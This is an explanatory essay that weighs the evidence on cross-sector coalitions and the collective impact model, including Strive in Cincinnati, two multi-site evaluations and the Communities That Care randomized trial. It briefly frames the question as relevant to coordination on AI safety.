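# Do cross-sector coalitions with shared metrics work, and what does this mean for AI safety coordination?

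## What is a cross-sector coalition with shared metrics?

A cross-sector coalition is a standing group of organizations from government, business, the nonprofit sector or research that work on one problem together. Cities and regions have used them to improve school results, clean up rivers, house homeless people and reduce teenage drinking. Members stay independent, and the coalition usually has no power to give them orders. They commit to a common goal. In more structured coalitions, they also commit to shared measurement, which means they all collect and report the same short list of indicators, called shared metrics, in the same way.

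The best-known model for such a coalition is collective impact, which Kania and Kramer (2011), two consultants at the nonprofit firm FSG, proposed in the magazine article *Collective Impact*. They contrasted it with "isolated impact", the usual practice in which a funder looks for the one organization with the best program and pays it to grow. They argued that problems such as bad schools and polluted rivers come from the behavior of many groups, so no single group can fix them. Collective impact is meant for problems where nobody knows the answer in advance and nobody has the authority to impose it. They did not recommend it for tasks that one or a few organizations can handle, such as funding scholarships or building a hospital.

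The risks of advanced AI fit that description, and people who want AI companies, governments, academics and civil society groups to coordinate on them would also need an agreed goal, agreed measurements and someone to run the meetings. Social programs have used this approach for long enough to be one of the few sources of evidence on whether it changes anything beyond the meetings themselves.

Cross-sector coalitions are much older than the term "collective impact." Henig, Riehl and colleagues, in *Collective Impact and the New Generation of Cross-Sector Collaborations for Education*, trace them back to the settlement houses that served immigrant neighborhoods around 1900. Federal programs such as Model Cities followed in the 1960s, and then the "comprehensive community initiatives" of the 1990s, which tried to transform whole poor neighborhoods and mostly fell short. Some critics therefore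 call collective impact new packaging for old ideas, but the term caught on. By November 2015, the article that introduced it had drawn 435,210 page views, and an online forum for practitioners had nearly 13,000 members. Of the 182 education coalitions that Henig and colleagues found in the United States in January 2015, nearly 60 percent had started before 2011, and more than a quarter of those older ones had since adopted the term. Henig and colleagues also suspect that some groups adopted the label without the model, which makes it harder to find out whether the model works.

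### Cincinnati

The lead example in the 2011 article was StrivePartnership, or Strive, an education coalition covering Cincinnati, Ohio, and the cities of Covington and Newport across the river in Kentucky. It grew out of conversations between the president of the University of Cincinnati and the head of KnowledgeWorks, an education foundation. According to *Needle-Moving Community Collaboratives*, a case study by the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, the region, which one local college president called "program rich" but "system poor", had plenty of programs for young people, but they worked separately and in different ways.

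Strive launched in August 2006 without creating a new program or asking donors to spend more. More than 300 leaders, including school officials, foundation heads, business executives and eight university and college presidents, agreed on five goals for every child: be ready for school, have support in and out of school, succeed academically, enroll in college, and graduate into a career. A one-page "roadmap" showed the stages between birth and a first job. The participating organizations then split into 15 networks by type of work, such as tutoring or early childhood education. Each network met with a facilitator for two hours every two weeks, and Strive published an annual report card on the whole region.

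### The five conditions

From Strive and a handful of other cases, Kania and Kramer drew five conditions that they held to be typical of success.

A common agenda means that members agree on what the problem is, the main goals and a joint approach, though they can still disagree about much else. Organizations that think they work on the same issue often define it differently, and the differences do no visible harm until the organizations try to act together. In Cincinnati, funders reinforced the agenda. Duke Energy asked every education grant applicant whether it belonged to the Strive network, and the Greater Cincinnati Foundation adopted Strive's report card as its own measure of progress.

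Shared measurement makes that agreement concrete. In Strive, organizations doing the same type of work, such as preschools, all reported on the same criteria. In theory, this keeps members working toward the same goals, lets them hold one another accountable, and shows them patterns that no single member could see. The preschools, for instance, found that children lost ground over the summer before kindergarten. They all introduced a summer session at the same time, and Kania and Kramer report that average readiness scores rose 10 percent in a year. Progress was harder to sustain than this suggests. Former Strive leaders, writing in Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), recalled that the percentage of children ready for kindergarten stayed in the low to mid 50s for several years.

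Agreeing on shared metrics is hard work. A 2012 follow-up article by Kania, Kramer and Fay Hanleybrown in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a homelessness coalition in Calgary, Canada, whose members found they were using thousands of separate measures between them. They cut these to eight, with common definitions. According to the article, coalition members resist common measures partly because they fear looking like poor performers.

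In a coalition with mutually reinforcing activities, each member does what it is good at within one plan. In the Elizabeth River Project, a cleanup coalition in Virginia, members agreed to an 18-point plan. One group built public support, another recruited companies willing to cut their pollution voluntarily, and a third coordinated the science. The reasoning is that the causes of a problem depend on each other. For example, better after-school programs will achieve little if children start school far behind.

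Continuous communication means frequent meetings. In the coalitions Kania and Kramer studied, chief executives met in person every month or every two weeks, usually with an outside facilitator, and could not send a deputy. The meetings are meant to build trust, which takes years because members have to see for themselves that the group decides on evidence and does not favor one organization's priorities. Many of Strive's leaders first came hoping for money, but Kania and Kramer say they stayed because they learned things.

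Backbone support is a separate staff that runs the coalition, because members have no time to spare for this work. The staff convenes meetings, manages data and handles logistics, and the 2012 article adds strategy, public outreach and fundraising to its duties. Strive judged that a project manager, a data manager and a facilitator were enough to begin with. Its budget was $1.5 million a year, against $7 billion for the organizations it coordinated. The financial argument for the model is that coordination pays for itself many times over if it makes the $7 billion even slightly more effective. That argument needs evidence that coordination has this effect.

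### From meetings to outcomes

The five conditions can improve outcomes for children, such as reading, only through a chain of intermediate steps. *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation of 25 initiatives, describes this chain in four stages. First, the conditions are put in place. They then produce early changes, such as more trust between partners, wider use of data or more attention from politicians. Early changes lead to systems changes, meaning changes in how core institutions like schools, agencies and employers behave, and these lead to population changes. Systems changes can be informal, such as a one-off staff training session, or formal, such as a new policy that requires certain skills of all staff. Formal changes are more likely to last.

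Cincinnati's preschools illustrate the sequence. This table roughly follows the former Strive leaders' account in Nonprofit Quarterly, but the division into stages is an interpretation.

| Stage | What happened in Cincinnati | What a coalition could count |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Strive's partners set a shared goal for school readiness and tracked it | Meetings held, members reporting data |
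| Early changes | Data linked good preschool to readiness; nearly 10,000 people signed a pledge of support | Partners using the data, pledges |
| Systems changes | Voters approved a 2016 ballot measure that brought in $15 million a year for preschool | Money committed, places funded |
| Population outcomes | More children arrive at school ready to learn, if the plan works | Share of children ready for kindergarten |

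The last column mixes population outcomes with process metrics. A population outcome is a change in the people or environment that the coalition exists to help, such as a higher graduation rate or a lower death rate. A process metric measures what members do. *Learning and Evaluation in the Collective Impact Context*, an FSG guide by Preskill, Parkhurst and Splansky Juster, gives the example of a job-training coalition. Its process metrics could include the kinds of course on offer, the number of people who enroll and the share who finish. The number of trainees who find work is closer to the goal, but it still covers only the trainees. The population outcome is the region's employment rate. A coalition could fill every course without changing that rate, for example if its graduates took jobs that other local people would otherwise have had.

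Process metrics are still useful because population outcomes move slowly. Preskill and colleagues warn that it is often unreasonable to expect much progress on the shared indicators in the first two or three years. They also call the successful realignment of organizations a "monumental achievement" in its own right. That is too generous, because early steps can succeed without leading to better outcomes. Partners may come to trust each other while their institutions carry on as before, or the institutions may all adopt a policy that does not work. Early progress is a reason to keep going and look again later, but it is weak evidence that children are better off.

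### What "34 of 53" can and cannot show

The 2011 article did report population outcomes. Of the 53 indicators of student success that Strive tracked, 34 had shown positive trends in the four years since its launch, including high school graduation, fourth-grade reading and math, and readiness for kindergarten. Other reports gave higher shares. *A Regional Education Initiative Worth Striving For*, by the local journalist Kearns, reported 40 of 53 in 2010, and the 2012 article reported 81 percent of a list that by then had 34 measures.

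Each of these figures compares an indicator with its own past and records only the direction of change, so a rise of half a point counts as much as a rise of twenty. More important, the comparison leaves out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the coalition. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers estimate it from similar places that had no coalition.

An invented example shows the difference it makes. A town forms a coalition, and over five years its graduation rate goes from 60 to 70 percent. Three similar towns nearby form no coalition, and their average rate goes from 60 to 68 percent over the same years, perhaps because the state changed its exams or the economy improved. The estimate of the coalition's effect is then

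(70 − 60) − (68 − 60) = 10 − 8 = 2 percentage points.

If 500 students reach graduation age each year, the town has 50 more graduates a year than before. About 40 of them would have graduated without the coalition, and about 10 graduated because of it. A report card would show the full 10-point rise. Trends can also hide a coalition's benefit. If a recession lowers the coalition town's rate by 3 points while the other towns lose 7, the coalition has prevented a 4-point loss, but a count of positive trends would record the indicator as a failure. Kania and Kramer seem to have been making a similar point when they noted that Strive's gains came despite a recession and budget cuts, but without comparison cities they could only guess what would have happened without Strive.

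There are good reasons to think that much of Cincinnati's improvement had other causes. *How Cincinnati Turned Its Schools Around* (Nathan 2008) reports that the district's four-year graduation rate rose from 51 percent in 2000 to 79 percent in 2007, but Strive existed for only the last year or so of that period. Nathan credits reforms that began in 2000 with support from the Gates Foundation, including smaller schools, more freedom for teachers and the removal of weak principals. He advised the district on those reforms, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but the dates do not depend on his opinion. Bridgespan counted Cincinnati's graduation gains from 2003, three years before Strive began.

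Other changes took place while the coalition was working. In 2008 the district started an intensive program in 16 weak elementary schools, and it later opened health and social service centers in 36 schools. GE's foundation contributed $25 million over eight years. Strive helped with some of this work, for instance by recruiting 1,000 tutors, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the other efforts. In the Star Tribune's *In Cincinnati, they're closing the achievement gap* (2014), the district's superintendent said she was not sure which initiative was having the most impact, and that researchers could work it out if they wanted to.

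If each of the 53 indicators had an even chance of rising, 26 or 27 would rise on average, and 34 or more would rise by luck only about three times in a hundred. That calculation makes the result look stronger than it is. It treats the indicators as independent, but scores and graduation rates from the same three school districts tend to move together. It also assumes that half of such indicators would normally rise. If 60 percent were rising in comparable cities, about 32 of the 53 would have risen in Cincinnati without a coalition.

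Single indicators also fluctuate more when they cover few people. Bridgespan's *Cincinnati and Northern Kentucky*, a follow-up to the earlier case study, reported that college enrollment among Covington's high school graduates fell from 65 to 50 percent in one year. Covington had only about 150 graduates, so the drop amounts to about 22 students.

Even a comparison group can mislead, because places that form coalitions may differ from places that do not. The 2012 article lists three preconditions for starting a coalition: an influential champion, money for at least two or three years, and a widespread sense of urgency. A town with all three might well improve without a coalition. But Henig and colleagues found that large cities with education coalitions tended to be poorer and more unequal than those without, which could make improvement harder. A careful study needs comparison towns that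 resemble the coalition town in these respects and whose outcomes were already changing in the same direction before the coalition began.

Of the 182 coalitions whose websites Henig and colleagues examined, 40 percent had a section for data or outcomes, 25 percent tracked any data over time, and 14 percent showed figures for a comparison group of students. StriveTogether, the network that grew out of Strive, awards a community the title "Proof Point" when 60 percent of its indicators hold steady or improve from year to year and its leaders can show that they have changed how local systems work, according to its *Greater Cincinnati recognized for improving outcomes for students across region*. Communities do not have to compare their results with those of other places. Strive was the first to receive the title, ten years after its launch. Kania and Kramer had conceded in 2011 that evidence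 for the approach was "still limited".

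## Do collective impact initiatives improve outcomes?

Two research teams have evaluated collective impact across many communities, and their results seem to contradict each other. In 2018, Stachowiak and colleagues at the evaluation firms ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute concluded that the approach had "undoubtedly contributed" to better population outcomes at all eight sites they studied in depth. In 2021, a team at Northwestern University found gains that it could credit to a coalition in only eight of 26 cases, and only one of those eight coalitions followed the collective impact model. Most of the disagreement comes from how each team chose its coalitions and what it compared them with.

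### Twenty of 25 sites improved

The Collective Impact Forum, a joint initiative of FSG and the Aspen Institute, commissioned the 2018 study. The researchers invited nominations through an FSG blog post, the Forum's email list and Twitter, and received more than 200. They kept coalitions in the United States or Canada that were over three years old and clearly had at least two of the five conditions in place. Phone calls to 39 of them and an advisory committee's review narrowed the list to 28, and 25 completed the study.

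Twenty of the 25 could show a population change. Eight had improved an education outcome such as high school graduation, four a health outcome, and all three that worked on homelessness had reduced it. Project U-Turn in Pennsylvania, for instance, saw the four-year graduation rate rise from 52 percent for the class that started in 2002 to 64 percent for the class that started in 2008. In Milwaukee, the birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17 fell from 52 to 18 between 2006 and 2015. (The report prints these as percentages, but they must be births per 1,000 girls.)

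These are before-and-after figures, like Strive's 34 of 53. The researchers checked that the data were sound, but outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to a coalition. Vermont Farm to Plate, a food coalition, qualified partly because jobs in the state's food system grew from 58,000 in 2009 to 64,084 in 2015. But 2009 was the bottom of a recession, and most of the American economy added jobs over the next six years.

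The way coalitions were selected also means that 20 out of 25 is not a success rate for collective impact. To get into the study, a coalition had to survive for more than three years, hear about the study from the model's promoters and want outsiders to examine it. Coalitions that had collapsed could not apply, and those with no results to show had little reason to apply.

The five sites without a population change may have been too young to serve as a comparison group. Two members of the research team wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that these sites had put the conditions in place less fully, which would fit the idea that the conditions matter. But the five sites had existed for only four to seven years, while the eight sites the team studied in depth had taken between four and 24 years to reach their results. A five-year-old coalition may have weak shared measurement and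 flat graduation rates simply because of its age.

### Process tracing at eight sites

To find out whether the coalitions had caused the improvements, the researchers visited eight of the 25 and used process tracing, a method for establishing the cause of an outcome within a single case, without a comparison group. The researcher lists the possible explanations, asks what evidence each would leave behind, and looks for that evidence.

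At each site, the researchers drafted a "contribution story", a chain running from the five conditions through early changes and systems changes to the population outcome, and the coalition's coordinator corrected it. During the visit, the researchers held one focus group with the backbone and governing members and another with other participants, led a two-hour discussion to test the links in the chain, and interviewed the coalition's evaluator. They then graded each link on how certain it was that the link existed and whether something else could explain the result just as well. The lowest grade means that the link is plausible but unproven. The next grade means that the evidence shows the link exists but can't rule out that the outcome would have happened anyway. The top two grades require the evidence to rule out rival explanations as well.

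In one example, the researchers' hypothesis was that the common agenda, shared measurement and backbone had increased political will and commitment. The rival explanation was that work on the problem since the 1980s had finally paid off. The researchers rejected this because the earlier work had made little progress until the backbone brought leadership and money. Their reasoning is reasonable, but it is still a before-and-after argument and rests largely on what people in the coalition remember.

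The researchers found strong evidence for the coalition's role and no plausible alternative explanation at three sites: the Elizabeth River Project, the Milwaukee Teen Pregnancy Prevention Initiative and Home For Good, a homelessness coalition in Los Angeles. For Home For Good, the main alternative explanation was a set of federal rules that agencies serving homeless people had to follow anyway. The researchers judged that the coalition had gone further than the rules required by getting agencies across the county to use one assessment and one system for placing people in housing.

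At the other five sites, they judged the coalition necessary but not sufficient. In Nashville, they credited academic gains to federal money and a high school reform model as well as to a coalition that worked with the school district. In Colorado, a coalition against prescription drug abuse had helped widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, while doctors were separately adopting new clinical guidelines and heroin prices were changing.

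"Necessary" is too strong a word for some of these cases, because it means the outcome would not have happened without the coalition. In San Diego, where the coalition worked on childhood obesity, the researchers wrote that the public health approach in use there could have produced similar results without collective impact. They also wrote that the data from these five sites suggested the work went faster, lasted longer or was of better quality because of the coalitions. The evidence fits this more modest claim better.

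The rural coalition in Franklin County, Massachusetts, which tries to reduce teenage drinking and drug use, did the most to separate its own effect from wider trends. It adjusted its figures for state and national changes and reported that these accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the decline. That is not quite the same as 80 percent of the decline, but it suggests that most of what happened in Franklin County was also happening elsewhere. The coalition also shares credit for the remainder with the schools' own prevention programs and other coalitions in the region. If 80 percent is at all typical, the raw trends at the other sites are very weak evidence of what their coalitions did.

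The grades for individual links also get weaker closer to the outcome. The researchers were most confident about the 14 links between the five conditions and early changes such as greater trust. They rated most of the 10 links from those early changes to systems changes as strong. Each of the eight sites had one hypothesis for the last step, from systems changes to population outcomes. Four were compelling, three left rival explanations open, and one was plausible. So the study supports the claim that coalitions get organizations to trust each other and change what they do, but it gives much less support to the claim that people end up better off.

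### The problem with choosing successes

The researchers chose the eight sites partly because they had succeeded, so visiting them could not have shown that collective impact fails. They scored the 25 sites on seven criteria and required each site they visited to have at least one verifiable population change and all five conditions in place.

Studying only successful coalitions can make coalitions look effective even when they make no difference. Suppose that 100 towns have strong coalitions and 100 have none, and that 40 towns in each group improve their graduation rates. A researcher visits eight of the 40 improving towns that have coalitions, and in each one sensible people explain how the coalition led to the improvement. She could not learn from those visits that improvement was just as common in towns without coalitions. She would need to visit the 60 coalition towns that did not improve,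 or the 40 towns that improved without a coalition.

Process tracing can partly overcome this if the evidence is specific enough. When a coalition hands out naloxone and people who overdose receive it and live, evaluators don't need a comparison town to see that the naloxone saved them. The Elizabeth River Project could point to oyster reefs paid for with federal and local money, and it linked its ability to attract funding to the strength of its backbone. But graduation rates have dozens of causes, and nobody can trace an individual student's graduation to a coalition's steering committee.

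Stachowiak and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations. They wrote that they did not compare collective impact with other approaches or try to prove causation. They also wrote that their data came mainly from insiders, because they had looked for informants who knew the coalition well and might be skeptical of it, and had left out people with no connection to the work. Their headline claim that collective impact "undoubtedly contributed" is much too confident given these limitations.

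The sponsors are another reason for caution. Six foundations paid for the study through FSG, among them the Gates, Kellogg and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, and funders and collective impact experts sat on the advisory committee. Spark had served as the backbone for several coalitions and had written a toolkit for backbones. ORS was evaluating a fund that gave money to the Forum. The contract gave the researchers sole control over their methods, and they say that FSG could comment on the findings only through the committee. But the choice of sites was enough to make the design favor the model, even if nobody interfered.

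### Northwestern's matched comparison

The Northwestern team set out to build the comparison that the 2018 study lacked. *Networks that Create a Social Impact*, the main report by Shumate, Wang and colleagues, covers 26 education coalitions, which it calls networks, in 11 states in the East and Midwest. The coalitions had 920 member organizations and served 1.3 million students, according to the project's data archive, *Network Effectiveness in Education* (Shumate and Doughtery, 2023). The US Army Research Office and the university funded the work, so the money did not come from the model's promoters.

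Thirteen of the 26 followed the collective impact model closely. Each had a backbone, a common agenda, frequent meetings of senior leaders, a plan for aligning services (usually from early childhood to career) and at least one baseline data report. The researchers paired each with a coalition in the same state that did not follow the model closely, in a community similar in size, racial makeup, poverty and employment. The matched coalitions most often lacked the data report and the alignment plan.

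They measured every coalition on the same three outcomes: fourth-grade reading, eighth-grade reading and high school graduation. To estimate the counterfactual they used a comparative interrupted time series. The "interruption" is the year a coalition started. The method projects each place's earlier trend forward, measures how far the actual result departs from that projection, and then subtracts the departure in places without a coalition:

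effect = (actual change − projected change) in the coalition's districts − (actual change − projected change) in other districts

The invented town from the previous section shows what this adds. Its graduation rate rose 10 points in the five years after it formed a coalition, while the rate in similar towns rose 8, so the simpler comparison credited the coalition with 2 points. Now suppose that the town's rate had already been rising by 1.5 points a year before the coalition existed, and the other towns' rates by 1 point a year. Over five years those trends alone would have added 7.5 points and 5 points. The new estimate is

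(10 − 7.5) − (8 − 5) = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 points.

The whole 2-point gain disappears, because the town was improving faster than its neighbors to begin with.

*Network Effectiveness in Context* (Shumate, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021), a working paper that gives the method in more detail, reports 78 such analyses, one for each coalition and outcome. Each predicted a district's score from the pattern across its state, after accounting for the share of students poor enough to receive subsidized meals, the share who were Black or Hispanic, and the number of students per teacher. The researchers averaged the gaps between actual and predicted scores (the residuals) over the years after the coalition began, giving larger districts more weight. They counted a coalition as a success if its average residual was at least 0.3 on any of the three outcomes.

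Eight coalitions, all at least three years old, met that standard. Four did so on one outcome, three on two, and one on all three. Results for the other 18 were indistinguishable from their state's trend.

### Which coalitions succeeded?

The researchers report that only one of the eight coalitions followed the collective impact model. That coalition is Learn to Earn Dayton, in Ohio. It joined StriveTogether in 2015, according to *Better Know a Network*, a profile by the Network for Nonprofit and Social Impact, the Northwestern lab that ran the study. The researchers' reports, working paper and podcast name six of the other seven, which are in Hartford, Connecticut; Grinnell, Iowa; Pittsfield, Massachusetts; Mount Vernon, New York; Wilmington, North Carolina; and Howard County, Maryland. Howard County is named in Shumate's podcast episode *County government in Networks for Social Impact in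 Education*.

It is less clear which half of the sample Dayton belonged to. The lab's appendix, the Network for Nonprofit and Social Impact's *The Networks that Participated in this Research* (2021), calls it "the matched network". That is possible because Ohio was the one state where both members of the pair were advanced collective impact coalitions. The collective impact half did worse either way, with 1 success in 13 against 7 in 13 for the other half if it included Dayton, and 0 against 8 if it didn't.

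Fisher's exact test measures how surprising such a split would be if the model made no difference. There are 1,562,275 ways to distribute eight successes among 26 coalitions, and 47,190 of them, about 3 percent, leave one of the two halves with at most one success. But Fisher's test ignores the pairing of the coalitions. If the eight successes fall in eight different pairs, as the published details suggest, a fairer test is to treat each pair as a coin toss and calculate how often eight tosses would come out at least as lopsided as seven to one.

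| Split (model against matched) | Fisher's exact test | Test that respects the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 against 7 of 13 | p = 0.03 | p = 0.07 |
| 0 of 13 against 8 of 13 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.008 |

The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the five conditions make coalitions succeed. If they did, the half that had put them in place should have done better, or at least no worse. But the samples are too small for the result to be firm evidence that following the model does harm. Communities may also adopt the full model because their schools are in trouble, and the matching could not capture everything that led them to adopt it.

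### How much the Northwestern study can support

The Network for Nonprofit and Social Impact's executive summary, *The Networks for Social Impact in Education Series*, overstates the evidence when it calls the gains in the eight communities "conclusive evidence" of impact. Every district scores somewhat above or below its prediction, with or without a coalition, so some will clear any threshold by luck. Suppose the threshold of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations, which would fit the working paper's description of one Iowa coalition's scores. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 38 percent of ordinary districts would clear the threshold on any single outcome, and more would clear it on at least one of three, which comes to ten or more of 26. Averaging over several years and districts reduces the role of luck, so the true figure is probably lower, but eight successes may be no more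 than chance would produce.

Small districts are especially prone to this. The one coalition that did better than predicted on all three outcomes appears to be Grinnell's, which serves nearly 2,000 students, or about 150 in each grade. A few unusually good classes could lift its average.

The data also had important gaps. Ohio and Connecticut had no usable scores from before the coalitions began, so the researchers could compare districts there only afterward. Those states contain two of the eight successes, Dayton and Hartford, which are also the researchers' main examples of good design. Districts in both places scored higher than their demographics would predict, but they may have done so before any coalition existed. Massachusetts had no fourth-grade reading scores, and three coalitions in Wisconsin and North Carolina had no graduation data, so the coalitions affected had fewer chances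 to be counted as successes.

Other limits could have hidden real effects. The researchers had to use district-wide scores, although eight of the coalitions worked in only some of a district's schools. If a coalition raises reading scores by 5 points in a fifth of the schools, the district average rises by 1 point. Starting dates are also uncertain. A state office created the Anne Arundel County Partnership in Maryland in 1993, but the partnership adopted collective impact only in 2015, and it is unclear which year should count as the interruption.

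The comparison groups were also imperfect. Some of the matched coalitions were early collective impact groups or aspired to become one, and all of those in Wisconsin used some version of the model. On the West Coast, the researchers gave up looking for a pair because they could not find a community that was not using collective impact. The "other districts" in each state had no known link to a coalition, but coalitions are easy to miss. The Wallace Foundation's *Building Impact Executive Summary* (2023) notes that 58 of the 100 largest American cities had at least one cross-sector education coalition in 2015. If some comparison districts had coalitions that worked, the study would underestimate the effect.

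Missing baselines and diluted scores make it harder to tell whether coalitions work at all, which weakens the finding that only eight succeeded. They weaken the comparison between the two halves less, because they affected matched coalitions as well as collective impact ones. They do not easily explain why the coalitions that followed the model more closely did worse.

### What the successful coalitions had in common

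The Northwestern team also used qualitative comparative analysis to find which designs were associated with success, meaning combinations of features that appeared among successes and not among failures. In four of the eight successes, members learned from one another how to improve their own services and also coordinated those services so that one picked up where another left off. Hartford, for example, brought tutoring, after-school programs, and dental and mental health care into schools, and worked with an outside evaluator for several years. Three others were small coalitions in less poor communities whose members shared decisions and created new programs together. Grinnell, for example, set up programs for summer learning and school attendance, among others.

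The results are suggestive at best, because the method had too few cases. The working paper sorts 26 coalitions by five features, which would make 32 possible combinations even if each feature were a simple yes or no. The findings also changed between versions. The design that fits neither pattern is Pittsfield's in the main report and Wilmington's in the working paper. The main report recommends combining learning with coordination in communities with high poverty, but the journal version of *Network Effectiveness in Context*, by Shumate, Dougherty and colleagues, links that combination to small coalitions in places with more resources.

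It is also uncertain whether poverty makes success less likely. Of the 26 coalitions, 13 worked in communities with above-average poverty. Three of those succeeded, compared with five of the other 13. If poverty made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

The Gates Foundation has backed the learning approach on a much larger scale. Since August 2018 it has funded 24 organizations to support 38 networks of middle and high schools in 23 states, according to Visible Network Labs' *Lessons from the Social Network Analysis of the Networks for School Improvement* (2023). The supporting organizations act much like a backbone, and the foundation convenes them to learn from each other. But the members are all schools, which do the same kind of work and have the same basic goals, so these networks do not have to get a business, a city agency and a charity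 to act together. Their results are therefore evidence about whether schools can learn from one another, but only weak evidence about collective impact.

### Why the two studies disagree

Set side by side, the two studies differ at almost every step.

| | Stachowiak and colleagues | Shumate and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 25, of which 8 studied in depth | 26, in 13 pairs |
| How chosen | Nominations; the 8 had already improved an outcome | 13 that followed the model, 13 similar communities |
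| Outcome | One that each coalition was working on | The same three school outcomes for all |
| Counterfactual | Judged from interviews, documents and group discussions | Other districts in the state, before and after |
| Main result | The coalition contributed at all 8 | Gains at 8 of 26, one of which followed the model |

Shumate and colleagues think the findings disagree mainly because earlier work lacked a counterfactual. They point out that the 2018 study looked only at collective impact coalitions, and that many case studies relied on people's impressions or on raw gains, which may simply reflect statewide changes. They are right, and this probably explains most of the gap. They also had a stake in the question, since their study was the first test of a rival framework that two of them had developed, but anyone can check their conclusion about collective impact against public school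 data.

The choice of outcome explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Both included Franklin County's coalition. In 2018 the researchers judged it by teenage substance use, which it was founded to reduce, and credited it with contributing to a reduction. Northwestern judged it by eighth-grade reading and graduation, and it is not among the seven named successes. Both findings could be correct, because a coalition that persuades nine school districts to teach the same drug prevention course might well reduce drinking without changing reading scores. Judging all coalitions by the same outcomes stops them from picking whichever indicator happened to improve, but it also misses benefits they were aiming for.

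That defense does not work for the Coalition for New Britain's Youth in Connecticut, the only other coalition in both studies. Early reading was one of its goals, and the city won national awards for its work on reading and school attendance. Northwestern does not name it as a success either, but does name its matched partner, Hartford. Connecticut's missing baselines make this a weak comparison, but it shows that a city can win awards and community recognition while its scores are no better than expected for its state.

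The two studies also test different claims. Stachowiak and colleagues asked whether a coalition with all five conditions can contribute to a better outcome, and they make a good case that one did at a few sites, such as the Elizabeth River. The Northwestern team asked whether communities that follow the model do better than similar communities that organize themselves in some other way. A funder choosing between approaches needs the answer to this second question, which so far is no. Neither team could fully determine whether having any coalition is better than having none, because communities decide for themselves whether to form one. Researchers have been able to assign towns at random to Communities That Care, the prevention program that Franklin County's coalition uses.

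## What do randomized trials of community coalitions show?

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when communities choose whether to form a coalition, because it makes energetic leaders and generous donors equally likely in both groups. Researchers have run two large randomized trials of coalitions in the United States. Communities That Care, a system for preventing teenage drug use and delinquency, was tested in 24 small towns, where it kept some young people from ever starting. The HEALing Communities Study tested coalitions to prevent opioid overdoses in 67 counties, cities and towns, and did not show that they reduced deaths.

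### Why researchers randomize whole towns

Trials of community coalitions have to randomize whole towns rather than individuals. A coalition works through schools, police, clinics and local media, which everyone in a town shares, so researchers can't expose one child to it and shield a classmate. Each town that gets a coalition needs its own staff and budget, which keeps the number of towns small.

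The number of towns matters more than the number of people in them, because children in the same town resemble each other. They sit in the same classrooms and know the same shops that sell beer to minors. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of children, m is the number per town, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns rather than within them. The Communities That Care trial followed 4,407 children, or about 184 per town. If ρ were 0.02, they would supply about as much information as 950 unrelated children. Surveying more children in the same towns would barely help, since with that ρ no town can ever count for more than 50.

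A trial with few towns therefore has low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect. The coalition and control towns are also more likely to differ by chance. The Communities That Care researchers matched similar towns within states into 12 pairs and tossed a coin to decide which town in each pair would get a coalition. Even so, 27 percent of the children in the control towns were Hispanic, against 15 percent in the coalition towns, and 40 percent had a parent who had finished college, against 49 percent. These figures come from Rowhani-Rahbar, Oesterle and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of the Communities That Care Prevention System on Adolescent Handgun Carrying*. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could do so only for characteristics they had measured.

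The towns are also not necessarily typical, even though they were randomized. In all 24, the mayor or city manager, the school superintendent and the police chief had agreed to take part, so the results apply to places whose leaders are willing.

### How a Communities That Care coalition works

J. David Hawkins and Richard Catalano developed Communities That Care at the University of Washington. Its entry in Blueprints, a registry that rates prevention programs, describes five phases. In the first, organizers judge whether the town is ready and identify the leaders whose support they need. In the second, those leaders attend a training session and appoint a prevention board or give the job to an existing coalition.

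The third phase is diagnosis. Students fill in a survey about their own drug use and delinquency. It also covers risk factors, such as family conflict, poor grades, friends who use drugs, or a belief that drugs are easy to get, and protective factors, such as attachment to parents. The board picks the two to five factors that look worst in its town, then checks which local services already deal with them.

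In the fourth phase, the board chooses programs to fill the gaps. Two towns can end up with quite different plans, but both must choose from a list of programs that have already worked in studies. In the fifth phase, local providers deliver the programs while the board monitors them. Providers fill in checklists, and board members or supervisors observe 10 to 15 percent of sessions to check whether the instructor is following the program. The town later repeats the survey and adjusts its plan.

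Most of collective impact's five conditions are here under other names, including a shared goal, a common set of measures and paid staff. Collective impact has no equivalent of the list of tested programs, because Kania and Kramer meant it for problems where nobody knows the answer in advance. Blueprints recommends at least a half-time coordinator, and estimates a first-year cost of about $128,000 for one community with a full-time coordinator, excluding the programs themselves.

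### What happened to the 4,407 children

The 12 coalitions in the trial had 516 members in total, according to *Community mobilisation approaches to preventing adolescent multiple risk behaviour*, a 2024 review. Starting in the 2004–05 school year, each coalition ran between one and five programs a year, including parent training, tutoring, mentoring and drug-prevention lessons. The researchers asked the coalitions to focus on ages 10 to 14, so any effect would have time to appear within the five years of the original study. The researchers surveyed the children repeatedly from fifth grade into adulthood, and at least 92 percent took part in each wave through twelfth grade.

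| Survey | Whether young people had ever started | What they were doing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 8 | 32% less likely to have started drinking, 33% less likely to have started smoking | 5.7% had binged on alcohol in the past two weeks, against 9% in control towns |
| Grade 10 | Fewer had started drinking, smoking or delinquency | Less smoking, delinquency and violence |
| Grade 12 | 31% more likely never to have drunk alcohol | No significant difference |
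| Age 19 | Overall effect in males only | No significant difference |
| Age 21 | 49% more likely to have stayed off alcohol, tobacco and marijuana | No significant difference |

The strongest results are from eighth grade, reported in Social Development Research Group's *Community Coalitions Can Prevent Youth Substance Use and Delinquency* (2021) and Social Work Today (2009). The difference in binge drinking was about three fewer binge drinkers per 100 students. *Sustained decreases in risk exposure and youth problem behaviors* (2012) reported that differences in both columns remained two years later, after trial funding for the programs had ended.

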